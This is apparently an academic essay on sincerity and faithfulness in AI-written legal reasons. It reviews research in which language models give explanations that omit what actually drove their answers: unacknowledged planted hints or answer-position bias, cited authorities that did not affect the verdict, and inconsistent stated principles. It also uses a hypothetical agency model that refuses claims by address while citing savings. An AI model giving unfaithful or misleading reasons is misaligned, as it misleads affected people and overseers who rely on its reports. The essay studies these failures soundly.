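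On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, set aside the injunction and reassigned the case, as Robinson (2026) reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The AI mistakes were only part of the reason, because the appeals judges also found serious legal errors in Wingate's orders. They complained that he had cut out the invented facts without explaining why his order should stand without them. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), a hostile post by a law firm that bans generative AI, quotes their opinion at length.

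Wingate's defence could be true. A judge may have several reasons that are each sufficient, so the result can stand even if one fails. But then Wingate should have been able to identify the reasons that remained. When a judge deletes some of his stated grounds and keeps the result without comment, readers will suspect that those grounds never mattered to him.

### More than a signature

Most of the courts' responses have been about accuracy. An AI task force for the federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* says the guidance urges judges to confirm and, where appropriate, disclose any use of AI tools. The courts declined to share the text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, though their administrative office told Senator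 Chuck Grassley that judges are accountable for all the work they do with AI.

Individual judges have set their own rules. Neals has barred his clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI. Particle News reports that Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of the cases it cites. Allison Goddard uses AI to produce first drafts of some orders and has written guidelines for her staff.

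Printing the cited cases will expose a citation to a case that does not exist, but it won't show whether the judge believes the argument. A draft could accurately cite twenty real cases for a conclusion she thinks is wrong. Similarly, disclosing what produced the text doesn't show readers whether anyone endorses it.

To endorse a draft, a judge has to know what it claims and believe that its reasons justify the decision. Being able to explain those reasons without looking at the page, as Birss could, is a good sign that she does. She must also be prepared to apply them when she dislikes the result. Otherwise, she has given lower courts the same kind of guidance as the judges who wrote about notice. If a stated reason fails, she has to reconsider the decision or say what else supports it.

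A judge who has already decided which side should win is likely to find a fluent argument for that side convincing. She may come to believe it sincerely, which would satisfy PJS′ even though the tool's argument was most of what persuaded her. Two of Re's suggestions would help. Courts could keep judges from using powerful writing tools until they have dealt with the opposing arguments, or they could have an AI write a dissent in every case and circulate it before the decision. Either would give the judge a real chance to reject the draft, and without that chance her endorsement means little.

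Outsiders would still find it hard to check whether a judge believes her stated reasons. Her instructions to a language model might show whether she asked for help deciding a case or for arguments to defend a decision she had already made. Similar records helped defeat the citizenship question on the 2020 census, but the protection judges have would probably keep their instructions private. Judge Wingate declined to explain his errors when the state's lawyers raised them, and the public learned about Perplexity only after a senator wrote to ask.

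## Whether machine-written reasons match what produced the verdict

A researcher can test whether a computer program's stated reasons had anything to do with its verdict by rerunning the case with one fact changed, as often as she likes. A judge can't be tested this way because she would remember her first ruling. The likely results depend partly on how the program produces its text.

### Three ways to produce a verdict and its reasons

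Some systems use one program to decide and another to write the reasons, as in the earlier example of a benefits agency. Suppose the agency decides claims with a classifier (a program that sorts files into categories). The language model that writes the letters works only from the claimant's file and the verdict, unless the agency also supplies the classifier's rules. But a classifier that learned from past cases may have no rules that anyone can write down.

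The program that writes the reasons may not read the same parts of a file as the program that produced the verdict. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a classifier to match cases with articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. It could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 80 percent of the training cases were longer, so the researchers gave it only the beginning and end of each long case. A language model that read the whole case might justify the verdict with a fact from the middle, which the classifier never received.

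El Kacemi and colleagues explained the verdicts with SHAP rather than a language model. SHAP scores each word by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. One can check these scores by running the classifier on the highest-scoring words alone and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. When the researchers retrained the classifier to reduce stereotyping, it performed as well as before, but in all five training runs the highest-scoring words reproduced its predictions less well. An agency that updates its classifier would therefore need to test the explanations again, even if the verdicts are no worse.

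A language model can also state a verdict and then give reasons for it. It computes each token from the text before it, so reasons written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. They may still describe what did, because the same network produced both and can reuse some of the calculations it made while reading the file. But the network could equally well take the verdict as given and write reasons that usually justify a verdict of that kind.

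In the third arrangement, the model writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it gives the verdict. The model then computes the verdict from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the outcome. But it may not, because the model still has the whole file, and one answer may already be more likely before the model writes the first step.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make the verdict depend more on the reasoning. They had language models choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice, and attached irrelevant labels to the summaries, such as a meaningless badge. The labels substantially affected the models' judgements and explanations. The effect was markedly smaller when the models first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries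 from those notes without changing the notes. This is good evidence that the procedure protects against misleading labels, but a model could ignore every label and still give reasons that played no part in its choice.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can seem plausible to a reader without being faithful to what produced the output. The letter about savings is plausible if the claimant's savings are above the limit, but it is faithful only if the savings led the program to refuse the claim. A reader can judge plausibility from the letter and the file, but to judge faithfulness she has to examine the program or experiment on it.

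Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, not on an unstated factor that the reasoning covers up. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes but not necessarily every calculation in the network. It must also be sound, but they do not apply this condition strictly, because a model can reason badly and a faithful account of its reasoning would then be unsound too.

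Because this test requires completeness, a model that cited the missed deadline but didn't mention the onions would fail it, although a judge who did the same could satisfy Schwartzman's PJS′.

### Changing the cited fact

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it cites, leave everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose the law denies a benefit to anyone with savings above $10,000 or a monthly income above $2,000. An agency's program refuses a claimant who has savings of $12,000 and an income of $2,300, and the letter to her gives her savings as the reason. A tester lowers the savings in her file to $9,000 and runs the program again, and it still refuses her. At least three different programs would produce this result, so it doesn't prove that her savings had nothing to do with the original refusal.

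| Change to the file | Program that applies both limits | Program that looks only at income | Program that looks only at her address |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Savings lowered to $9,000 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Income lowered to $1,900 | Refused | Granted | Refused |
| Both lowered | Granted | Granted | Refused |

The letter gives a legally sufficient reason in every case, but only the first program uses it. The tester can identify that program by changing the two facts separately and then together. If she changes only the savings, she can't tell whether the stated reason had no effect or was one of two reasons that were each enough to produce the verdict.

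She can avoid part of this problem by choosing claimants whose only legal obstacle is their savings. Suppose she finds 100 of them, all refused, and lowers their savings below the limit. The program now grants 60 of the claims. She also takes the original files and rewords a sentence in each without changing its meaning, and the program grants 15. Some of the 60 changes may therefore be due to the program's instability, and a fair estimate is that about 45 are due to the lower savings. The program still refuses 40 people who have no legal obstacle left, so their letters cannot have given the whole explanation.

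Such a control is especially important for language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a single run is weak evidence.

### Naming the law and following it

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied the counterfactual test to legal authorities. They used seven open models, which anyone can download and examine, with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, they instructed each model to reason step by step, name the statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and end with a verdict. They then changed the authority but not the facts and ran the model again, usually on 30 cases per comparison.

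| Benchmark | The model's task | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Decide whether the facts violate a given article of the European Convention | The article | 31.0–65.5% |
| SCOTUS | Decide whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a given area of law | The area of law | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Decide whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | The obligation | 43.3–50.0% |
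| CaseHOLD | Choose which of five holdings fits an excerpt that cites a precedent | The precedent's name | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of outputs. Their verdicts changed much less often, in 30 to 76.7 percent of cases on the two court benchmarks and at most 21.7 percent on CaseHOLD. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

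The CaseHOLD figure, though the most striking, is probably the least informative. The researchers replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text and the five possible holdings unchanged. A competent lawyer could often pick the right holding from that text without the case's name. The researchers acknowledge that the name may have been redundant rather than ignored.

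On the other benchmarks, changing the authority also changes the question. In one example, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. This seems to violate the right to private life in Article 8 but not the ban on torture in Article 3, so a model that follows the law should change its verdict when the article changes. In other cases the state may have violated both articles or neither, so the same verdict is correct for both.

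The researchers therefore ran a second test using only cases in which the correct verdicts differ, so a model that made no mistakes would have changed its verdict every time. The five models they tested changed their verdicts in 21.4 to 53.3 percent of the ECHR cases and 33.3 to 66.7 percent of the SCOTUS cases. On ContractNLI, six models did so in 50 to 66.7 percent of cases, though each percentage is based on at most twelve contracts.

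Some of the shortfall could be ordinary error. Suppose a model always applies the article it is asked about but gets only 80 percent of questions right. If its errors are independent, it will get both questions right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time. Its verdicts differ in both cases, so it would score 68 percent, about the same as the best models in these tests. A model that answered at random would score 50 percent. The clearest failures are those that ordinary error cannot easily explain. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 88.9 percent of the original Article 8 questions correctly. With the same accuracy on Article 3, it would be expected to score about 80 percent, but it scored 48.1. It may have been much worse at Article 3, or its verdict may have depended too little on which article it was applying.

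The authority did have some influence. Merely rewording the question changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent of verdicts on the ECHR cases, fewer than changing the article did. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest score on SCOTUS but an ordinary one on ECHR.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when each model settled on its verdict. After every sentence of reasoning, they estimated from the network's internal activity which verdict it favoured. On the ECHR cases, no model settled before it first named the article. This was almost inevitable, because the models were instructed to name an authority and usually did so in their first sentence. After settling, they named the article again in only 20 to 70 percent of outputs. The researchers hypothesize that the models name the law as a formality and then decide mostly on the facts.

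Their results do not cover frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers, and do not show how often a model would cite an authority without being told to.

### A working reason that is not the only one

When the decision rules are known, it is easier to tell a reason that played no part in a decision from one of several that were each sufficient. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) used exact rules to make decisions and had language models explain the refusals, usually after showing them the rules. US public housing rules bar families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a suitable home. When both conditions applied, the model Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets were too high. This was true, and the assets rule alone required the refusal. But a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would still be refused because of the home.

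An explanation must generally cite at least one fact from every independent ground for refusal. Otherwise the applicant can change everything it mentions and still lose. Arunkumar V worked through every combination of facts in seven rule systems, four for computer access and three for public benefits. In six of them, for at least 95 percent of refusals with several grounds, no single correct reason was enough to help the applicant. These are shares of possible combinations, and real applicants may face several grounds for refusal less often.

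This seriously complicates the counterfactual test. A researcher who saw only the housing family's two refusals might conclude that the model had cited a reason that played no part in its decision, when it had cited one of two that did. It is also a practical problem for the family, because the explanation was faithful but left them with bad advice.

The study covered 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and other recent models from the leading developers. When a refusal had several grounds, the five frontier models cited enough facts 92 to 99 percent of the time. These five and the four open models that reasoned before answering did worse as the number of grounds increased, and six of the nine fell below 80 percent when there were four or more. The high scores don't show that a frontier model can tell what happened inside a separate program, because these models could work out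 the grounds from the rules. They could not do that for a classifier whose rules nobody can state.

A model may also reject something because it lacks a feature, and a tester can then add that feature. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave six small open models a question and short profiles of several possible answers. Each model picked one and explained what another lacked. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model chose that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

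In the main comparison, which used three models and 387 questions, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. This difference was not statistically reliable with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four.

Rastogi's strongest result was that adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile led the model to choose that profile more often if the model had criticized it than if the model had not mentioned it. So a test without an irrelevant sentence for comparison would overstate how much the stated reason affected the choice. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile contained what the model said it lacked.

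### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Work on unfaithful chains of thought goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe. Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models began to favour that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on some tasks. They never mentioned position in their reasoning, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

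Later researchers put a suggested answer into the question and looked for cases where a model adopted it. In those cases, explanations from two early-2025 models acknowledged the suggestion only about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a model might use a suggestion to check its own working. Its explanation would then be incomplete, but the working it described could still have helped produce the answer.

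Other failures are less misleading. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, which combined something near 36 with something near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method does give 95, so the model had offered a sufficient reason for its answer but left out part of the operative one. Models also sometimes make a mistake in one step and correct it later without saying so. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 and then use the correct value of 13.

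According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some researchers test a chain of thought by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a single step. These methods are better suited than planted suggestions to finding out whether the written steps affect the answer.

Barez and colleagues argue that many researchers trust chains of thought too readily. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 relied on the written reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer. Three of the 13 papers in law and finance did so, but that sample is too small to say much about those fields. They object to treating a chain of thought as sufficient without further checks, but they want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring.

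### Explanations that help predict verdicts

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best evidence that a model's stated reasons do match what produced its answer. They think tests with planted suggestions have become less useful because newer models are swayed by the suggestions less often. Their own test assumes that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

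They gave a model a short description of, say, a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease and why. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would answer for a patient who differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and *B* the share with it, the score is

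> (*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is one third. A score of zero means the explanation did not help the predictor.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11 to 36.5 percent. The result also held when the researchers used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. The score was highest on a set of diabetes cases, at 42.8 percent on average, and lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6 percent.

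The failure was especially clear in one of those dilemmas, where a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle and killed the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Across the models tested, all five predictors gave the wrong answer for between 5 and 15 percent of explanations.

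An explanation might help a predictor because it is sensible, even if it contains nothing about the model it describes. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 family scored 35.9 percent with its own explanations and 31.7 percent with those from other models.

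So other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Self-explanation has a real but small advantage, and most of the predictive value seems to come from reasons that any capable language model would have suggested. This is fairly good news for an agency that uses one language model to explain another's verdicts. It is less reassuring if a classifier trained on the agency's old decisions makes the verdicts, because it may have learned to refuse people from certain addresses, which no language model would guess from the file.

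Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives an average, so it can't show whether any single explanation is accurate. It covers yes-or-no questions that gave the models no obvious incentive to hide anything. It also relies on similar cases already in the data, which may not differ in the factor the model cited as its reason. *Position* (2026) describes a more direct version, in which researchers build the new case from the factors that the model's reasoning identified as decisive.

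Published evidence on the newest models remains patchy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but does not cover it systematically in its safety reports.

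### Whether models can report their internal states

The small advantage of self-explanation suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment it reviews, models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

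A report can also be true by luck or training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, a type of neural network, because it was trained to write that, without examining its own structure. The paper counts a report as introspective only if, among other conditions, it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. A letter that always gave the claimant's savings as the reason would be accurate whenever the program had used savings, but the stated reason would not depend on what the program did. In the paper's experiments, models could report accurately but did not do so consistently.

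In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly whether a model's internal state causes what it reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, they detected a pattern of internal activity associated with the word "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Its report therefore depended on the internal state rather than merely matching it.

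Only a small part of what the model represents seems to be available for such reports. The researchers divided the model's internal representation of each concept into a part linked to words it might say and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent.

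Processing that the model can't report can still guide what it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the reportable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the reportable patterns, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could hardly do any multi-step reasoning.

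A language model that grants or refuses benefits is also classifying. If it does this the way it classifies sentiment, some of what influences the verdict may never reach the part of the network that it can report on. Deciding a claim that requires several steps of legal reasoning would probably depend more on that part. The experiments did not include legal decisions, so both points are extrapolations. The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

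A model's reports about itself may improve with training, but they can lag behind its behaviour. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models to have certain preferences and then asked about them in a separate conversation. The models acted on the preferences long before they could describe them accurately. A language model trained on an agency's past decisions might therefore learn to refuse people from a certain neighbourhood before it could report doing so.

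## Whether a duty of sincerity can apply to a machine

Suppose the benefits agency's classifier refuses a woman's claim mainly because of her address, and the language model writes to her, "We refused your claim because your savings are above the limit." Her savings of $12,000 do exceed the legal limit of $10,000, but they did not affect the decision.

Something seems wrong with this letter, though it isn't obvious that anyone has been insincere. Perhaps a program's output can't be sincere or insincere. If language models have beliefs, the duty of sincerity might apply to the model that wrote the letter. Faithfulness might be a better standard for machines than sincerity, or the duty might belong to the officials who send the letter.

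### Text that nobody means

By Schwartzman's definition, a statement that the speaker doesn't intend to make is neither sincere nor insincere. If a language model intends nothing, this is true of every sentence in the letter. PJS′, the principle that a judge must publish a reason she believes sufficient and offer no others, then doesn't apply to any of those sentences.

The person who mixed up Justices X and Y meant to say something else, and would correct herself if a friend pointed out the slip. On this view, the language model had no other message in mind, so the letter is more like a fuel gauge reading. A gauge that shows half a tank when the tank is empty is neither lying nor misspeaking, but a driver who relies on it can still run out of fuel.

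The nature of judging may lead to the same conclusion. A judge may not order a result that she can't justify in legal terms, and while deciding, she must apply the standards that she will later cite. On this account the opinion is part of the decision, and the person who decides must also justify the decision. A text that reads like an opinion isn't one if it isn't part of a legal decision. The agency's letter fails this test because the classifier produced a refusal without any check on whether there was a lawful reason for it.

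Some people go further and argue that no AI system could pass, because none understands the law. Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. A turnstile lets through only passengers who have paid, but it isn't following a rule about fares. On this view, an AI system reproduces the pattern of past decisions without grasping the reasons for them. Discretion makes the problem worse. When a statute lets a judge excuse a short delay, her colleagues' earlier choices don't bind her, and she has to decide for herself. A system trained on those choices will tend to repeat the most common one.

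The claim about understanding depends on what AI systems can do and on what counts as understanding, so people will have to reconsider it as the systems improve. The claim that whoever decides must also justify holds up better, because even a very capable language model can't justify a decision that a separate classifier made on other grounds. But the claim doesn't exclude a single model that works out its reasons before it decides. It also has to be loosened somewhat to fit human courts, where a judge can justify her decision by endorsing a clerk's draft.

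Even if the program has no duty of sincerity, someone may still have wronged the claimant. If a dealer sells a car knowing that its fuel gauge sticks at half, the dealer, rather than the gauge, deceives the buyer.

### Whether a language model believes what it writes

On some accounts of belief, a language model might have beliefs. If believing that savings above $10,000 bar a claim means being disposed to reason and act accordingly, a good model has many of the right dispositions. It will state the limit when someone asks, apply it to a new file and correct a letter that misstates it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Two studies give this view some support. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help predict their later answers, and Gurnee and colleagues found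 evidence that at least some of a model's reports depend on its internal state.

However, in the dilemma about the car, GPT-5.2's answer stopped following its stated principle when the men and women changed places, whereas someone who really held the principle would have kept to it. Dennett's standard is also undemanding. He was willing to apply it, in a limited way, to a thermostat, which presumably lacks what a duty of sincerity requires.

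A model that has beliefs might still not be asserting anything. On one common account, a person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, so she should defend it when challenged and withdraw it if she can't. A model can do some of this within a conversation, such as by pointing to the bank statement in the file. But the agency may have replaced the model by the time the claimant complains, and the model has no job or reputation to lose if its statement is false.

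The letter also begins with "we". The model wrote it for the agency, as a speechwriter writes for a minister. Speechwriters have their own beliefs, but nobody takes the minister's speech as a statement of them. To call the letter insincere, one would have to show both that the model rejects what it wrote and that it was writing on its own behalf.

The agency could investigate the first of these. Suppose it takes 100 files and, without revealing the classifier's verdicts, asks the model whether the law bars each claim. The model answers yes for 90 and no for 10. The agency then tells it that all 100 claims failed and asks for letters, and the model produces 100 confident explanations. Ten of those letters give reasons for refusing claims that, according to the model's earlier answers, the law does not bar. An official should read those ten first, whether or not the model has beliefs. If it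 does, the letters resemble an advocate's brief for a conclusion she doubts.

This test compares the letters with the model's own answers, so it provides no evidence about the classifier. A model could give the same answer every time, with or without the verdict, and still be wrong about why the classifier refused a claim.

### Whose belief counts

Under PJS′, the same judge, J, decides the case, believes the reason and makes it known. In the agency's system, no single person or model does all three. The classifier turns a file into a score, and it may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief about what the savings rule requires. The language model might have such a belief, but it took no part in the decision. Its explanation may be entirely sincere, like that of a law professor who later defends a ruling, but whoever made the decision still hasn't justified it.

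The belief that matters should therefore be that of someone who can reverse the decision, because that person can act if they believe the reason is insufficient. In most agencies only an official has this power, but an agency could give the language model a small share of it by letting the model return a file when it finds no lawful ground for the refusal.

Suppose the classifier refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them unlawfully. If the model has to write a letter for every refusal, 100 letters will contain a bad reason, however well it writes. Now suppose the model can instead return files to an official, and returns 80 of the 100 unlawful refusals and 45 of the 900 lawful ones. Officials then have 125 files to read, and only 20 letters with bad reasons go out.

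A sincere judge discards arguments that she thinks are bad. This check also discards bad arguments, and an agency can use it without settling whether the program believes anything. The letters that remain might still be unfaithful, because a claimant's savings can make a refusal lawful even if the classifier responded to her address.

### Faithfulness compared with PJS′

A standard that asked only for faithfulness would avoid the difficulty of establishing belief in a machine, because researchers can test faithfulness. But it would differ from sincerity in each clause of PJS′. The table's right column uses Barez and colleagues' demanding version of faithfulness.

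| | PJS′ | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| (i) What qualifies a reason | The judge believes it is sufficient to justify the decision | It helped to produce the decision |
| (ii) Publication | She makes it known to the people the decision governs | Not required |
| (iii) Other reasons | She may leave some out, but may not offer any that she thinks insufficient | The explanation includes every critical cause, good or bad |

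Faithfulness is stricter than PJS′ because it requires a stated reason to have contributed to the decision. The judge who disliked the smell of onions would therefore fail it. Judge J, who relied on the tenant's lease and left out the ground he preferred, could also fail it if that ground influenced him.

Faithfulness is weaker in another respect, because it doesn't require anyone to think the reason is a good one. If an agency wrote to a claimant, "We refused your claim because of your address", the letter could be faithful even though the agency would be admitting that it had no lawful basis for the refusal.

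Faithfulness doesn't require publication either. A researcher could establish it in a technical report that no claimant ever sees. PJS′ does require publication, but only in the weak sense of making the reasons available. Schwartzman notes that the state might sometimes have a stronger duty to make sure that citizens learn them. A claimant who receives a list of 400 numerical weights may need similar help, because she has the explanation but can't use it.

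Four cases show how the standards can come apart.

| Case | Is the stated reason sufficient? | Does whoever decided believe it is? | Did it help to produce the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge dislikes the onions and cites the deadline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Classifier uses the address and the letter cites the address | No | No sign of a belief | Yes |
| Classifier uses the address and the letter cites savings | Yes | No sign of a belief | No |
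| Classifier uses savings and the letter cites savings | Yes | No sign of a belief | Yes |

The letter that cites savings when the classifier used the address would satisfy Martin Golding, who thought that whether a decision is justifiable depends on how good the reasoning is. The claimant may have lost little, since her savings do disqualify her. But suppose her neighbour has savings of only $8,000, and the classifier refuses his claim because he lives on the same street. If her letter had mentioned the address, her lawyer might have discovered the classifier's use of it before the neighbour was refused.

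This is a reason to insist on causation more firmly for a classifier than for a judge. The judge who believes that the deadline justifies her ruling will probably apply it in later cases, even if the onions influenced her this time, so her belief helps people predict her decisions. The classifier has no such belief. If it ignored savings in this case, there is little reason to expect it to apply the savings rule in the next one.

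Schwartzman's argument from public scrutiny supports the same conclusion. He observes that when a court gives no reasons, people may guess at them, but that criticizing a guess is no substitute for examining the court's actual grounds, which may be unrelated to the guess. When a language model is given only the file and the verdict, the reasons it generates are the same kind of guess, and the agency then issues them as its official reasons.

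Faithfulness can therefore replace belief as the link between a stated reason and later decisions. But a faithful reason may not justify the refusal, so someone or something still has to check whether it does.

### The people who send the letter

Officials choose to send the language model's text to claimants as an explanation, so they can mislead people whatever the model believes. Whether they do depends largely on how they word the letter. "You are not entitled to this benefit because your savings are above the limit" is a claim about the law and the claimant's bank balance. An official can check it in a few minutes and sincerely send it without knowing how the classifier works. "We refused your claim because your savings are above the limit" is also a claim about why the refusal happened. To send that sincerely, the official needs evidence about the classifier, such as whether its decision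 changes when a tester lowers the savings in a file.

Few claimants will notice the difference between these sentences. To avoid misleading them, an agency could write that a program first refused the claim and that an official then confirmed the refusal because of the savings rule. The official must actually have done so, and must have been free to decide otherwise.

If candor means not misleading people, it covers only what officials do knowingly. Officials who have never tested their explanations may not know that the explanations are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. But they know they haven't checked, and when they state the cause of a refusal in a letter, they imply that somebody has. If a test later shows that the classifier often refuses people whose savings are below the limit, the officials can no longer plead ignorance if they keep sending the same letters.

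Responsibility can also get lost between organizations. A company would mislead the agency if it advertised its letter-writing model as a way to find out why a classifier reached its verdicts, when the model is given only the file and the result. The caseworkers may assume that head office has tested the system, while head office relies on the company, whose contract is written on the assumption that a caseworker reviews every claim. Each of them can sincerely believe that someone else has checked the reasons. It would help to name one official who must endorse each letter and can reverse the refusal.

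The number of letters is a serious obstacle. Suppose the agency sends 10,000 a month and an audit finds that 2 percent, or 200, give a legally insufficient reason. An official who signs them all can believe that any one letter is probably right. A judge in a close case may be no more confident, but she has considered the case. Schwartzman gives credit to a judge who tries diligently and in good faith to justify her decision, even if she fails, and an official who hasn't opened a file can hardly claim to have been diligent about it. Reviewing the letters at five minutes each would take about 830 hours a month, or the full-time work of five or six people, which is expensive but feasible for an agency of that size.

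Schwartzman's argument from respect still holds once the duty falls on people, because a claimant, like a losing party in court, should be able to show that the stated reasons are wrong. Suppose the claimant proves that half of the $12,000 belongs to her sister. If an official accepts this and pays her, the agency has treated its stated reason as a reason. But if the agency instead runs the file through the classifier again, gets another refusal because of her address, and has the language model write a letter about something else, then nothing she could have proved about her savings would have changed the outcome.

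Fallon's objection to official lies survives too, because the agency's officials are still citizens' servants when a program drafts their letters.

A judge may take more care if she expects public criticism, and so might the people who maintain a classifier, but the classifier itself won't. Published reasons can also prompt people with relevant information to come forward, but the savings letter would prompt the claimant's sister to send the agency bank records when its classifier had responded to the address. Critics also can't identify a bias against certain streets by reading letters that all cite savings. For public scrutiny to be effective, the agency would have to publish its tests and its refusal rates for different groups as well as its letters. The benefits could then be large, because correcting one classifier may change thousands of decisions.

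### Making the verdict depend on the reasons

Engineers could avoid some of these problems by building a system in which the reasons come first and the verdict depends only on them. Let *F* be the claimant's file, *R* the stated reasons and *V* the verdict. The designs differ in what each program receives:

A machine can reach a verdict from the facts and then generate reasons from both the facts and the verdict. With chain of thought, it generates reasons from the facts first, then reaches a verdict from both the facts and those reasons. In a reasons-first system, it also generates reasons from the facts, but the verdict depends only on the reasons.

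In a reasons-first design, the program that decides receives the stated reasons but not the file. If it applies fixed rules, two claimants with the same stated reasons must get the same verdict, and a claimant's address can affect the result only by changing those reasons. A chain of thought does not guarantee this, because the verdict also depends on the file.

In a simple version for the benefits agency, a language model would fill in a form from the claimant's file, recording savings of $12,000 and a monthly income of $2,300. Ordinary software would compare these figures with the legal limits and list every limit she exceeded. The letter would then give all the grounds for refusal, so she wouldn't reduce her savings only to learn that her income was also too high.

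The main weakness is that prejudice can enter through the findings. Suppose the law also counts a partner's savings, and the claimant shares a flat with a man. The language model has to decide from the file whether they are a couple, and it might require less evidence for people from certain streets. The software would then apply the rule correctly, and the letter would truthfully state that the couple's savings were above the limit. But the address would have decided the case, just as the judge went looking for a deadline because of the smell of onions.

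Even so, the claimant is better off than she would be with a letter written after the verdict. She can dispute the finding that she has a partner by producing a separate lease. If an official then corrects the form, the software will recalculate the verdict, so her evidence can change the result. A tester also knows to check the model's findings, and can change the address in a set of files to see whether the model then finds that more claimants have partners.

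Reasons written in ordinary prose are riskier than reasons entered on a form. The first model might describe people from some streets more harshly, and a second model deciding from that description might respond to the tone. Engineers could restrict the reasons to fixed entries, or have another program reword them before the second model receives them. Tapwal and colleagues' procedure, in which models scored summaries from their own notes, works on a similar principle.

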